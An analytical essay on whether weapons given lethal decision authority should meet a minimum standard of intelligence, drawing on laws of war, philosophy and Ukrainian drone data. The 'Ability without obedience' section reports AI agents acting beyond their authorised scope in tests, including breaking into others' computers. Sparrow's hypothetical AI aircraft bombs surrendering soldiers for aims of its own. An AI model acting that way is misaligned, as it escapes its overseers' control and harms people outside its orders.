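# A minimum standard of intelligence for weapons that decide whom to kill

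## What it means to let a machine decide to kill

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Navies have used such weapons since about 1980, mostly against incoming missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that existing systems strike missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It also says armed forces are loosening those limits as they bring artificial intelligence into targeting. If they remove those limits, a machine may come to hold lethal decision authority over people, meaning permission to decide to strike a particular person or object without human approval of the attack.

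One way to regulate that permission is to set a minimum standard, the lowest level of ability a machine must show before it receives lethal decision authority. Treaty drafts and military directives usually refer to reliability (how often a system does what its task requires under stated conditions), human judgement or human control rather than intelligence, and the reader has to work out what each term requires of the machine.

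The United States Department of Defense and the ICRC both define autonomous weapons in nearly the words used above, but with "engage" in place of "attack". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view. In September 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a close variant, which adds the verb "identify" and covers systems capable of attacks that cause loss of life. All these definitions depend on what the weapon does after activation. The usual assumption is that people choose the category of target and the weapon finds the members, and none of the definitions implies that the weapon chooses the category itself.

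### One attack, step by step

Israel Aerospace Industries builds a loitering munition called Harpy, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and flies over an area searching for enemy radars. Sari (2026) uses it as a model case in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Before launch, people decide that hostile radars are the target, load a library of their signals and set the search area. When the weapon detects a radio emission, it compares the emission with the library to identify the source. If the two match, it decides to attack and strikes without anyone confirming the decision.

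Authority passes to the machine at the decision. People chose radars as a category, and Harpy chose this radar.

Under NATO's procedure for planned attacks, staff officers put a candidate target on a list. They validate it by checking that the information about it is accurate, that it is a lawful military objective and that the rules of engagement permit the attack. They then rank it against other targets and approve it. The crew that carries out the attack must still confirm that the object they find is the approved target. With Harpy, a match with its library replaces both validation and approval.

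The American HARM missile also homes on radar emissions, but when a crew fires it at a radar that staff have already located and approved, people have made the decision to attack before launch, and the missile uses the signal only to hit more accurately. Sari notes that the missile moves toward Harpy's class if the crew widens its instructions so that it may attack any radar of a given type within a search area. The same hardware can therefore have lethal decision authority on one mission but not on the next. The chair of the UN expert group drew a similar line, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026. A system falls within the definition if personnel have named only a class of targets and the system finds the individual objects, but not if they have picked out a particular enemy formation for it to attack.

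The verb "identify" is more ambiguous than this account suggests, and Sari finds at least five meanings of it in the UN debates. In the weakest sense, a system identifies an object when its sensors detect it. In the sense that now dominates, the system matches the object to a stored profile, as Harpy does. In the most demanding sense, it determines that the object is a military objective that the law allows one to attack. A rule that machines must "identify targets correctly" would therefore require very different abilities depending on the sense, and a weapon could satisfy it by matching profiles without any ability to determine whether a target is lawful.

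No weapon now in service is likely to perform the whole sequence by itself, from discovering a target to validating it legally. The weapon most often suggested as an exception is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a loitering munition that forces in Libya reportedly used against retreating fighters in March 2020. A UN panel said it had a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that even if the panel was right, its account does not establish that the drone did the earlier work of developing and validating targets. He considers full autonomy of that kind unrealistic for now, because a deployed weapon lacks a headquarters' computing power and network connections, and because judging whether a source is credible is still hard to automate.

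### Automated, autonomous, intelligent

An automated machine gives a fixed response to an input its designers foresaw, as a thermostat does. An autonomous machine, in the stricter engineering sense, is given a goal and works out which actions will achieve it. Most definitions of autonomous weapons don't distinguish between the two. Lundgren and Wood observe that the standard view includes both purely mechanical devices and the most sophisticated software.

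Some authors and governments have defined autonomous weapons in ways that require more ability. British doctrine once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the United Kingdom to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard require an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and that may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test a weapon that rewrites its own rules well enough to field it lawfully, so the definition makes autonomous weapons unlawful from the start. This objection is weaker against Taddeo and Blanchard, who make rule-changing optional. It has force against demanding definitions in general, since they let a government avoid regulation by arguing that its weapons are not intelligent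 enough to count.

A minimum standard needs the broad definition because it separates permission from ability. Autonomy is what a machine is allowed to do alone, and intelligence is its ability to reach goals across varied and unfamiliar situations. A machine can have a lot of autonomy and very little intelligence, or the reverse.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy brought into service in 1980 and that more than twenty other states have adopted. It searches for targets, detects them, evaluates the threat, tracks it, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input during the cycle. Its targets include military aircraft, so it can kill people. A sailor can switch it off, which in the usual shorthand places a human "on the loop" (able to intervene) rather than "in the loop" (needed for each attack). The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) nevertheless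 classes Phalanx as "out of the loop", because a person's capacity to monitor and react is so far behind the machine's. The British government, by contrast, argued in 2018 that Phalanx detects objects according to parameters its controller has set and does not select targets by any reasoning of its own.

Whichever label is right, Phalanx needs little intelligence because its operating conditions are narrow. Operating conditions are the targets, place, time, weather and civilian presence for which people have tested and approved a system. At sea in wartime, an object flying fast and straight at a warship is very probably a missile, so the people who restricted the gun to that setting had already made most of the judgments needed to identify a target.

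An anti-vehicle mine has less ability still. It explodes when a vehicle presses on it or comes near, and it does not distinguish a tank from a bus. Lundgren and Wood count landmines as autonomous weapons under the standard definition. Sari excludes them because a mine only reacts, without applying criteria or choosing between candidates. Most participants in the UN talks likewise leave mines to the separate treaty rules that govern them. The exclusion makes sense for drafting a treaty, but a mine still uses lethal force with almost no intelligence and with nobody approving the individual explosion. It is tolerable, if at all, only because of where people have laid it and whom they have kept away, and it does not adjust when those conditions change.

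### The software at issue

Weapons that operate in a wider range of conditions need better recognition, which machine learning provides. Not every military drone uses machine learning to attack, and a remotely piloted drone may leave every targeting decision to its operator. A drone that does select targets typically uses a small computer-vision model, because the aircraft can carry only limited computing power. The model takes images from the camera, marks the regions that resemble categories in its training data (a tank, a truck, a person) and gives each a score. Somebody has to set the score at which a resemblance counts as a match. *Warfare* notes that the technology is very similar to the vision software in self-driving cars, with different training data, so civilian companies in effect advance the military version too.

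Larger software systems used at headquarters do not fire weapons themselves. Lawyers call them decision-support systems, and by definition a human must make at least one decision between their output and an attack. The American Project Maven applies computer vision to video and satellite images to detect, classify and track objects for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly compares telephone, image and location data before it generates an alert, for instance to confirm that a flagged telephone number is at a certain address.

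Large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and produce text in response to instructions, are not autonomous weapons when staff use them for planning and targeting. They can condense reports, compare courses of action or draft a list of proposed targets, but the person who approves the list holds the lethal decision authority. How meaningful that authority is depends on what the person still does, and Sari acknowledges that some automated processes may reduce the operator's decision to confirmation. A minimum standard that covered only weapons would not apply to these models, even where their errors determine who appears on the list. But the definition of an autonomous weapon can also be stretched too far. Lundgren and Wood point out that if "select" and "engage" no longer refer to physical attack, a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them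 tailored messages could count as one.

In military writing, "intelligence" usually means information about an adversary, not the ability of a machine. When officers check the quality of the intelligence behind a target, they ask whether the information is accurate and current and whether its sources are credible. A very simple sensor can supply excellent intelligence in this sense.

### What the law asks of an attacker

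Whatever the software, three rules of war apply to the attack, and each calls for judgement.

The principle of distinction permits attacks only on combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Even an armed soldier in uniform is protected if he is badly wounded or trying to surrender, though to a camera he may look much like one who is about to fire. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) lists wounded, sick and surrendering combatants among the people whom autonomous weapons put at risk.

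Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose a radar stands on the roof of an apartment block. The commander has to estimate how many residents are at home and how much destroying the radar tonight would help. The second estimate depends on the plan for the rest of the operation, which a sensor cannot observe.

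The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians. For example, a blurred image may show a truck that matches the profile of an ammunition carrier, on a road to a market. Someone must then judge whether there is time to look again from another angle, or whether to call off the strike.

These duties bind the people who plan or decide on an attack. Lawyers disagree about when those people must finish verifying the target if the weapon selects it after launch. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the operator must complete the verification before launch and that nobody may delegate a legal assessment to a machine. Sari replies that the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, which the operator does not yet know when launching a Harpy. Proportionality raises the same problem, because nobody can weigh the harm to people living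 beside the radar until the weapon has found it.

The ICRC's reading keeps responsibility with a human being. It works well where everything in the search area that could match the profile is a lawful target and no civilians are near, roughly the conditions in which Phalanx operates, but it is hard to satisfy in a town. On Sari's reading, part of the verification takes place inside the machine after launch, so whether the attack is lawful depends partly on how well the machine does it.

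Many states and campaigners demand meaningful human control, which means that people must understand an attack and influence it enough to answer for it. But the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as the news outlet Anews explains. An officer who doesn't steer every shot but allows one type of target, in a small area, for twenty minutes, may have more control than an operator who has three seconds to approve a recommendation. The text that the UN expert group adopted in September 2026 requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records that the text no longer mentions predictability, reliability or explainability, although an officer who sets limits on target, area and time needs a fairly predictable weapon to know what he has authorised.

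## Why require a minimum of intelligence at all

An officer who launches an autonomous weapon leaves to it some judgements that he would otherwise make himself or give to a soldier. The argument for a minimum standard starts from what he needs to know before he does that. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A lawful attack requires certain judgements, such as whether the target is a combatant and how many civilians the strike would probably harm.
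2. Anyone who delegates such a judgement must have good grounds to expect that the delegate will make it well enough.
3. Nobody has those grounds without knowing what the delegate is able to do.
4. Therefore nobody should give a machine lethal decision authority before establishing that it can make the judgements left to it.

The conclusion covers only the judgements that people leave to the machine. If staff have already validated a particular bridge as a target, the weapon does not need to be able to tell which bridges are lawful targets. The argument also does not specify where to set the minimum standard, because the second premise leaves "well enough" undefined.

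Lawyers dispute how much judgement the law demands. The legal scholar Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics exaggerate it. An enemy in uniform is normally a lawful target whatever he is thinking. A soldier who wants to surrender has to show it by laying down his arms, raising his hands or waving a white flag, so the attacker only has to recognise a small set of outward signs. But a weapon may be unable to recognise raised hands through smoke. Heller also accepts that some cases depend on intention, mostly those of civilians who may be joining the fighting, and that machines will struggle to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The first premise still holds, though some of the judgements it refers to require perception more than ethical reasoning.

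Simpson and Müller (2015) give a reason for the second premise in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They call it negligent to give children tools that take technical and moral competence to use, even for a permissible task. Letting a learner drive off alone is likewise negligent, even if he doesn't crash. An officer who sends an untested weapon into a town imposes the same risk on the residents whether or not it harms anyone.

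The third premise can be defended against the objection that a good record is enough. A commander could know that a weapon had struck the right vehicle in every one of several hundred trials without knowing anything about how it recognises vehicles. That record is good evidence for conditions like those of the trials, but much weaker evidence for a different season, a different enemy or a street full of refugees, and in war people often can't choose which of these the weapon will meet. Intelligence matters to the argument because the commander relies on it when conditions differ from those of the trials.

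### Pilots, soldiers and medicines

Supporters of a standard can point out that people already have to demonstrate their ability before they are allowed to do dangerous work. Aviation authorities issue a pilot's licence only after written examinations, a minimum number of flying hours and a test flight with an examiner. The licence covers only the conditions in which the pilot has shown ability, so a new private pilot may fly in clear weather but needs a further qualification to fly through cloud on instruments. Armies teach recruits the basic rules of war and how to handle a rifle before sending them to fight.

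Examinations designed for people are a weaker guide to testing weapons than they seem, partly because they assume many ordinary abilities that a machine may not have. A flight examiner doesn't check whether a candidate can tell a person from a scarecrow, since every human candidate can. A recognition model might score well on tanks and trucks and still fail at something so basic that nobody thought to test it.

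People also have reasons to go on behaving well after they qualify. A careless pilot may die in the crash and a soldier who murders prisoners may go to jail, but neither danger nor punishment deters a weapon. A licence also covers only one person, whereas approval of a weapon would normally cover every copy of a model. Simpson and Müller draw this distinction for engineered products, where officials approve each large bridge individually but approve a drug as a type. A flaw in an approved weapon would be present in every copy and could appear in many places on the same day. But because the copies are alike, testing one reveals far more about the others than testing one recruit reveals about other recruits.

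Medicines are therefore a closer comparison than pilots. Simpson and Müller use mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. Regulators need to know how many patients hallucinate and how much protection the drug gives across the whole population, because one patient's hallucinations don't show whether it is acceptable. They do this because patients cannot judge the risk unaided. Simpson and Müller think public testing is also needed where a technology delivers its benefit by imposing risk on people who haven't agreed to it, such as civilians near a battlefield. Unlike a weapon, though, mefloquine has no enemy trying to make it fail.

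### Simple machines in simple settings

Phalanx guns and anti-vehicle mines already kill with very little intelligence, and Heller adds two naval examples. After a sonar contact, a helicopter crew can drop a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, which then seeks any submarine within range. During the Cold War the US Navy also had CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that compared acoustic signatures and released a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came near enough. Heller notes that states have long used such weapons without ethical objection. If they were acceptable, intelligence seems unnecessary, and a standard that required it would ban some of the least troubling weapons in service.

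But here, as with Phalanx, people make nearly all the judgements beforehand. A crew that drops a Mark 46 has to be satisfied that any submarine the torpedo could find would be a lawful target and that no civilians are close by. The objection succeeds against anyone who wants the same intelligence from every weapon, but the argument above requires only enough for the judgements people leave to the machine, which for some weapons will be close to none.

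A more ambitious version would ignore the weapon's ability and regulate only the setting. This has practical appeal because an officer can check a map and a clock more easily than a neural network (software whose behaviour comes from training on examples). It works as long as the setting doesn't change. Heller himself points out that up to fifteen minutes can pass between the launch of a cruise missile and its arrival, and that civilians may turn up in that time. A weapon that circles for hours leaves far more time for the setting to change, and somebody or something has to notice when it does. A person can do this over a radio link, but the philosopher Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, expects the enemy to attack that link early. When the link fails, the weapon either stops or relies on its own ability to detect that civilians have arrived.

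### Ability without obedience

A more able weapon may not be a safer one, though a minimum standard seems to assume that it is. Sparrow expects that a machine that learns from experience, and forms and revises its own beliefs, will soon do things its makers did not predict. The legal scholar Neha Jain, whom Heller quotes, argues that when machines choose their own means in an open environment, their programmers cannot write rules for every scenario, so some errors are inevitable.

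Greater ability also does not make a machine obedient. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that capable AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had acted outside their authorised scope during tests, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests raised concerns, including that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. These agents were not weapons, and people had set up some of the tests badly, but a less capable program could not have broken in. A standard that measured only ability could therefore approve a more dangerous machine than the one it rejected.

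This is a good reason to change the standard so that it also requires testing whether the machine keeps to the permitted targets, area and time. The second premise requires grounds to expect that the delegate *will* judge well, and we don't have those grounds if a machine can judge well but ignores its limits. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a developer can detect at least some failures to keep to limits and withhold the product.

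Developers can avoid some of the unpredictability by stopping a weapon from learning once officials have approved it, so that it is deployed with the same software they tested. This addresses Sparrow's worry about machines that change themselves. Jain's worry remains, because even an unchanging program meets situations that nobody tested. However, a commander doesn't need to foresee every act in order to delegate. He can't predict which route a good sergeant will take around a village, but he trusts the sergeant because he knows roughly how often and how badly the sergeant gets things wrong.

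The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser warn that obedience is also a danger, because a machine without moral judgement could not refuse an immoral order as a soldier might. Heller replies that some roboticists want to build basic rules of war into weapons in a form that an operator cannot easily override. Such a weapon would not strike a target that it had identified as civilian. This safeguard also depends on how well the machine can identify civilians.

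### Reasons and dignity

Some critics hold that no test score could entitle a machine to kill. In a 2015 paper, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offer two arguments for a moral objection that better technology would not remove. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions lays out the first in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015). The argument is that machines cannot exercise moral judgement, because they could do so only if moral judgement could be reduced to a complete list of principles, and it cannot. To support the claim that no such list is possible, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who thought that any code of conduct, however subtle, would eventually meet a case in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong.

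The first step of the argument is the weak one. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that programmers need not write the principles down, because a machine can infer patterns from many sample cases. Much of today's AI works this way, so an argument that depends on explicit lists is less convincing than it was. It is still unclear whether patterns learned from examples amount to moral judgement or only imitate its results.

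Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument would hold even if the imitation were perfect. They argue that a soldier should do the right thing for the right reasons, and that a machine has no reasons of its own. They compare such a machine to a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules of war but is unmoved by the moral reasons behind them. Many people would be uneasy about an army of such soldiers, even if it never broke those rules.

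Philosophical Disquisitions weighs that unease against saving lives by comparing a conscientious but slow soldier who picks a wrong target 20% of the time with a machine without morals that does so 5% of the time, and doubts that anyone should prefer the soldier. In a passage that Heller quotes, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser allow that a fall in expected civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might override their objection. Their position implies that a machine that only equalled human soldiers would still be the worse choice, and that it would have to do considerably better before anyone could justify using it. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020) take a harder line in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. According to Heller, they maintain that even a weapon that followed the principles of just war as well as soldiers do would lack the moral agency needed to use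 lethal force.

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, put the objection in terms of dignity. He wrote that a machine is "bloodless and without morality or mortality" and cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision, even if it is more accurate than a person. He wanted a human being to decide afresh each time, because he thought the victim otherwise becomes an object that a mechanical process has sorted for destruction. But Heyns had also said in a 2013 report that there might be a duty to use machines if they could be made to follow the law better than humans do. The two views are hard to reconcile unless one of them is weakened.

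Peter Asaro, another critic, focuses on proportionality, which requires whoever decides to weigh lives against military objectives. He argues that none of these has a fixed value, because the moral decision itself partly determines what they are worth. If he is right, testers would have no agreed answers to mark the machine against, a problem separate from any concern about the victim's dignity.

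In the later *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) also discussed the respect that combatants owe their enemies. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, replied that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. Heller makes the same case with examples. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet never sees the people it kills. Soldiers who fire a barrage shell an area without aiming at anyone in particular. In what the US government called signature strikes, drone crews attacked groups of unidentified men whose behaviour fitted a pattern.

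These examples show that one cannot consistently condemn autonomous weapons for their anonymity and accept the rest of modern warfare. But a reader could just as consistently conclude that the signature strikes were wrong as well. Heller admits that he can't refute someone who ranks dignity above the number of dead.

### The soldier in the comparison

More broadly, Heller complains that the critics compare machines with a soldier who doesn't exist. He takes an example from Human Rights Watch, in which two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier and their frightened mother runs after them. The organisation argues that a human would recognise that the mother is afraid and the children are playing, while a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it.

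Heller then changes the example so that the boys are fifteen and the soldier is a terrified new recruit who hasn't slept for thirty-six hours and has recently watched a friend die. With fighting all around him, he has to read the mother's face correctly, see that the boys are playing, conclude that they are no threat and lower his rifle before he fires by reflex. Psychologists believe that people make about 95% of their decisions by quick intuition, which is prone to error, and Heller expects the share to be higher in combat. He also cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

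This argument is persuasive against the claim that only a human could be good enough, since many humans evidently aren't. But it doesn't show whether a given machine is any better, and a poor recognition model could shoot the boys just as a tired recruit could. Heller concedes that a human would have the advantage if the toy guns looked real and the mother shouted nothing as clear as "play" or "toy".

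Heller concludes that people should make the important decisions earlier, when they are calm. In his view, they should choose a lawful target or class of targets in advance and establish that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. The engineers and officers who do this have time to think, although they can't see the situation the weapon will face. Heller rejects nearly every objection to autonomous weapons, but he still requires a test of ability before use.

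### Who answers for the machine

Sparrow's 2007 objection is harder to answer with a better test, because it gets stronger as the machine improves. He imagines an aircraft directed by an advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine knows they have surrendered, so the bombing is not an error, and it has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when a machine does it.

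The programmers built the machine to learn, so they could neither predict nor control what it later chose, and Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commander accepted a risk when he ordered the launch. Accepting that kind of risk makes an officer responsible for artillery shells that land off target, and Sparrow thinks it also made officers responsible for the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, a court that convicted the commander would punish him for a decision he didn't control. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer, and in such a way that people would owe it recompense for punishing it wrongly. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put a moral person in danger.

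Sparrow believes a just war requires someone to answer for each death. If no one does, he says, we treat our enemies like vermin. He also says the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why.

A minimum standard therefore creates a dilemma. If officials set the bar low, the weapon is a tool and its commander answers for it, but it may bomb a column of surrendering soldiers because it cannot recognise a surrender. If they set the bar so high that the weapon understands what surrender means, weighs the consequences and chooses, it may judge well, but it may also have become an agent whose choices nobody else can justly answer for. Sparrow puts child soldiers in the same position, because they act too independently for an adult to control them but are not responsible enough to bear the blame. He finds it easy to imagine machines reaching this stage, but difficult to imagine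 them advancing far enough to bear the blame themselves.

The dilemma holds only if judging well requires a machine to have aims of its own. The aircraft in Sparrow's example kills prisoners because it pursues aims beyond its orders. A weapon could become much better at recognising raised hands without acquiring any aims, and Sparrow notes that people normally regard smart bombs as a more reliable way to attack the enemy. Officials can therefore require better recognition without turning the weapon into an agent. Proportionality is more difficult. If Asaro is right that weighing lives against military gain partly creates the values being compared, a machine that did this well would be making something like a choice of its own, and Sparrow's question would arise again.

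Simpson and Müller deny that the middle region lets anyone escape responsibility in war. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted and armed children, and he and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Simpson and Müller do accept that nobody is fully responsible for some killings. Their example is the murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-olds in 1993, assuming the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. Nobody had armed those boys and sent them to kill, whereas somebody always deploys a weapon.

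Their comparison with driving is imperfect, because a learner who passes the test becomes responsible for how he drives, while a weapon that passes a test takes on no responsibility. All of it stays with the people who approved and launched the weapon. They may still not be to blame for some deaths. Simpson and Müller give the example of a bridge built to the required strength that collapses in a flood expected once in three hundred years. If the requirement was reasonable and everyone met it, nobody is at fault.

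Heller finds similar gaps wherever humans fight. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank commits no war crime, so Heller asks whether machines would make such blameless errors more often than soldiers do. He also describes a weapon that kills a group of policemen because it mistakes their uniforms for military ones. The officer who activated it didn't know about this weakness, but the programmer who tested it did, and a court could convict the programmer. A written record of what a weapon can and cannot do would make such cases easier to prove and make it harder for the officer to say that he didn't know.

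Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, likewise argues against Sparrow that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a more formal solution, "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to answer for whatever the machines do. That would meet Sparrow's complaint about unfairness to the officer, since the person has volunteered. But it would not by itself protect anyone on the ground, because a minister could sign without knowing how often the weapon fails to recognise a surrender.

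## Which abilities the standard would measure

Before measuring how often a weapon fails to recognise a surrender, testers must decide which ability to test. A weapon may be able to fly accurately towards a person but not recognise raised hands, or the reverse. A single score for general intelligence would not show which ability the weapon lacks.

M. L. Cummings, a robotics researcher and former US Navy fighter pilot, offers a way to distinguish such abilities in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017). She sorts tasks by the reasoning they require: skill, rules, knowledge or expertise. The first three come from a 1983 taxonomy by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, and she added expertise as the highest level. Uncertainty increases with each level, and she argues that automation gets harder as it does.

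Suppose an armed machine guards a checkpoint on a country road, and a man in a plain jacket walks towards it carrying a rifle. He may be a fighter about to attack, a farmer who keeps a rifle to protect his animals, or a soldier who has thrown away his uniform and wants to surrender.

### Skill and rules

At the level of skill, a machine uses a continuous stream of sensor readings to work out how far its state is from the intended one. It corrects the difference within seconds, and the next readings show whether the correction worked. Keeping a drone level and steering a missile onto a chosen point are both tasks of this kind. Student pilots spend most of their training learning to make such corrections with dials and controls. Cummings considers these tasks the easiest to automate, provided the machine has the right sensors, because equations can describe the feedback. The remaining uncertainty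 is mostly about measurement, and comes from things like a gust of wind or a blurred image.

At the checkpoint, skill keeps the man in the centre of the camera image and the gun pointed at him as he walks. It works equally well whether he is a fighter, a farmer or a surrendering soldier. A tester can measure it directly by how far the shots land from the aiming point.

A machine works at the level of rules when it has to choose among stored procedures. It receives a description of the situation, usually from its own recognition software, and works out which procedure applies. A pilot who sees a fire warning first steadies the aircraft, which takes skill, and then uses rules by looking up the correct procedure in the manual. Cummings puts Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, at this level because it can land itself if it loses its radio link. Phalanx, the naval gun, also belongs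 at this level. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives some of its criteria: whether the object is getting closer to the ship, could manoeuvre to hit it, and is moving at a speed between a minimum and a maximum.

Uncertainty grows at this level because the rules may not cover the situation. Cummings compares a drone with a driverless car. Both have clear rules of navigation, but the car has to act on uncertain estimates far more often. A drone at altitude needs little more than maps, the heights of obstacles and a list of no-fly zones. The car also has to track every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and estimate where each will be in a few seconds, with less reliable sensors.

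A rule for a weapon at a checkpoint might be to fire on anyone who carries a weapon past a marked line after two warnings, unless his hands are raised. An armed farmer who is hard of hearing may miss the warnings and keep walking. A surrendering soldier may hold his rifle above his head in both hands, and the exception protects him only if the software counts those hands as raised. If it does, a fighter who learns the rule can copy the gesture to get closer. A tester can stage these scenes to check whether the machine follows the rule, but that doesn't show whether the rule suits the situation.

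### Knowledge and expertise

When no rule fits, the agent has to build a model of the situation and work out what each plan would lead to. Cummings's example is US Airways Flight 1549, which lost both engines to a bird strike in 2009. The captain had to judge whether the aircraft could reach a nearby airport, and he chose to ditch in the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. At this level it is often unclear which rules apply, and an algorithm may be unable to identify the available options.

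Cummings writes that a drone could probably hit a fixed target on a military base, since many missiles already do. A drone hunting a particular person would also need knowledge. It would have to establish from live images that it had found the right person and that its weapon would kill nobody else. In 2017 she said that no drone could do this. The old British demand that an autonomous system understand "higher-level intent" also belongs at the knowledge level.

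For the machine guarding the checkpoint, knowledge means being able to use evidence that no rule mentions. Perhaps aircraft dropped leaflets the day before, telling enemy soldiers to surrender on this road. The man has walked 400 metres in the open, where an attacker would probably have used the ditch. Neither fact proves much by itself. The machine has to recognise that both are evidence of what the man intends, and then predict what a fighter, a farmer or a surrendering soldier would do next.

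Testers can observe whether a machine handles one unfamiliar scene well, but they can only infer that it would handle others. A scene is no longer unfamiliar once developers have trained the software on it.

Experts deal with the same incomplete information in less time. Under pressure, they assess the situation quickly and choose by judgement and intuition rather than comparing every possible plan. Cummings gives releasing a weapon as a typical case. An experienced guard with four seconds to act might step behind a concrete barrier and shout, because that is acceptable whoever the man turns out to be. A system that classified men with rifles perfectly might not find that option. A machine could wait longer than the guard because it has no life to lose, but waiting could still endanger the people behind the checkpoint.

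Expertise is the hardest of the four abilities to test. A tester can see what the machine decided, but experienced soldiers may disagree about whether the decision was right, so the tester infers expertise from how often the machine's choices match the soldiers' choices.

Cummings wrote that no autonomous system then in operation could reason at the level of knowledge or expertise. She argued that algorithms were too brittle for this because they consider only the variables that designers identified in advance and cannot generalise. This is now too strong as a claim about all AI, since current models do many things that nobody specified beforehand, but it describes weapons more accurately. The Ukrainian technicians interviewed for The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) also called their AI-enhanced drones brittle and limited in function. The newspaper reported that weapons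 able to identify, rank and pursue several categories of target without human action had not yet appeared.

### Hitting a target and choosing one

Drones with some AI guidance are now in daily use in Ukraine, and most published figures about them concern skill. The usual weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers using a video feed. Jammers near the target often cut the radio link just before impact. In terminal guidance, software steers the drone through the last stretch of the flight without the pilot.

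Underdog, a module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, divides the work between the pilot and the software. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, places a cursor over an object on the screen and approves the attack. The software then keeps the object in view and steers towards it, even if the drone loses its link to the pilot. Early versions could do this from 400 metres away, and the summer 2025 version could do it from 2,000. A reporter from The New York Times watched an unarmed drone chase a car around fields for half an hour, and the driver could not escape it. The test was easy because it took place in daylight, at low speeds and with no other traffic. At one point the pilot turned the drone around, and the screen briefly showed an option to lock onto the van he was sitting in.

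*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the best-known estimate, that around 10 to 20% of drone strikes succeed without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% succeed with it. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell autonomous navigation modules. Interviews can't establish that the piloted and AI-guided drones faced similar targets and jamming.

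The size of the gain also depends on the pilot. CSIS reports that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled operators succeed 30 to 50% of the time. Guidance that succeeds 70 to 80% of the time is about 1.4 to 2.7 times as good as those operators, less than the "three to four times" in the study's summary. Success is also loosely defined. Operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", meaning it will probably hit the tank but not necessarily a weak point.

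Almost the same numbers had appeared earlier in a forecast. In July 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50% of the time and new pilots as little as 10%, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The official predicted a hit rate of around 80% with AI. The prediction may have been a good one, but some of the people interviewed later may have been repeating a familiar number.

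Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, is credited with a direct-hit rate of over 70%, a figure DroneXL (2026) traces to a sales pamphlet. But a Ukrainian captain and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. Both accounts could be true if skilled pilots do better with a clear signal and the software does better once jamming starts.

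A government trial is better evidence, because every drone faces the same task and the seller doesn't choose it. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* describes one that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in 2026 with Brave1, the country's defence technology accelerator. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. The tenfold rise in the headline is in the number of AI-guided strikes, not their accuracy.

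Detecting the vehicle requires more than steering towards a point that a pilot has marked. But to test whether the drone can choose its targets, testers would also need to include vehicles that it must leave alone, such as a bus or an ambulance, and count how often it attacked them.

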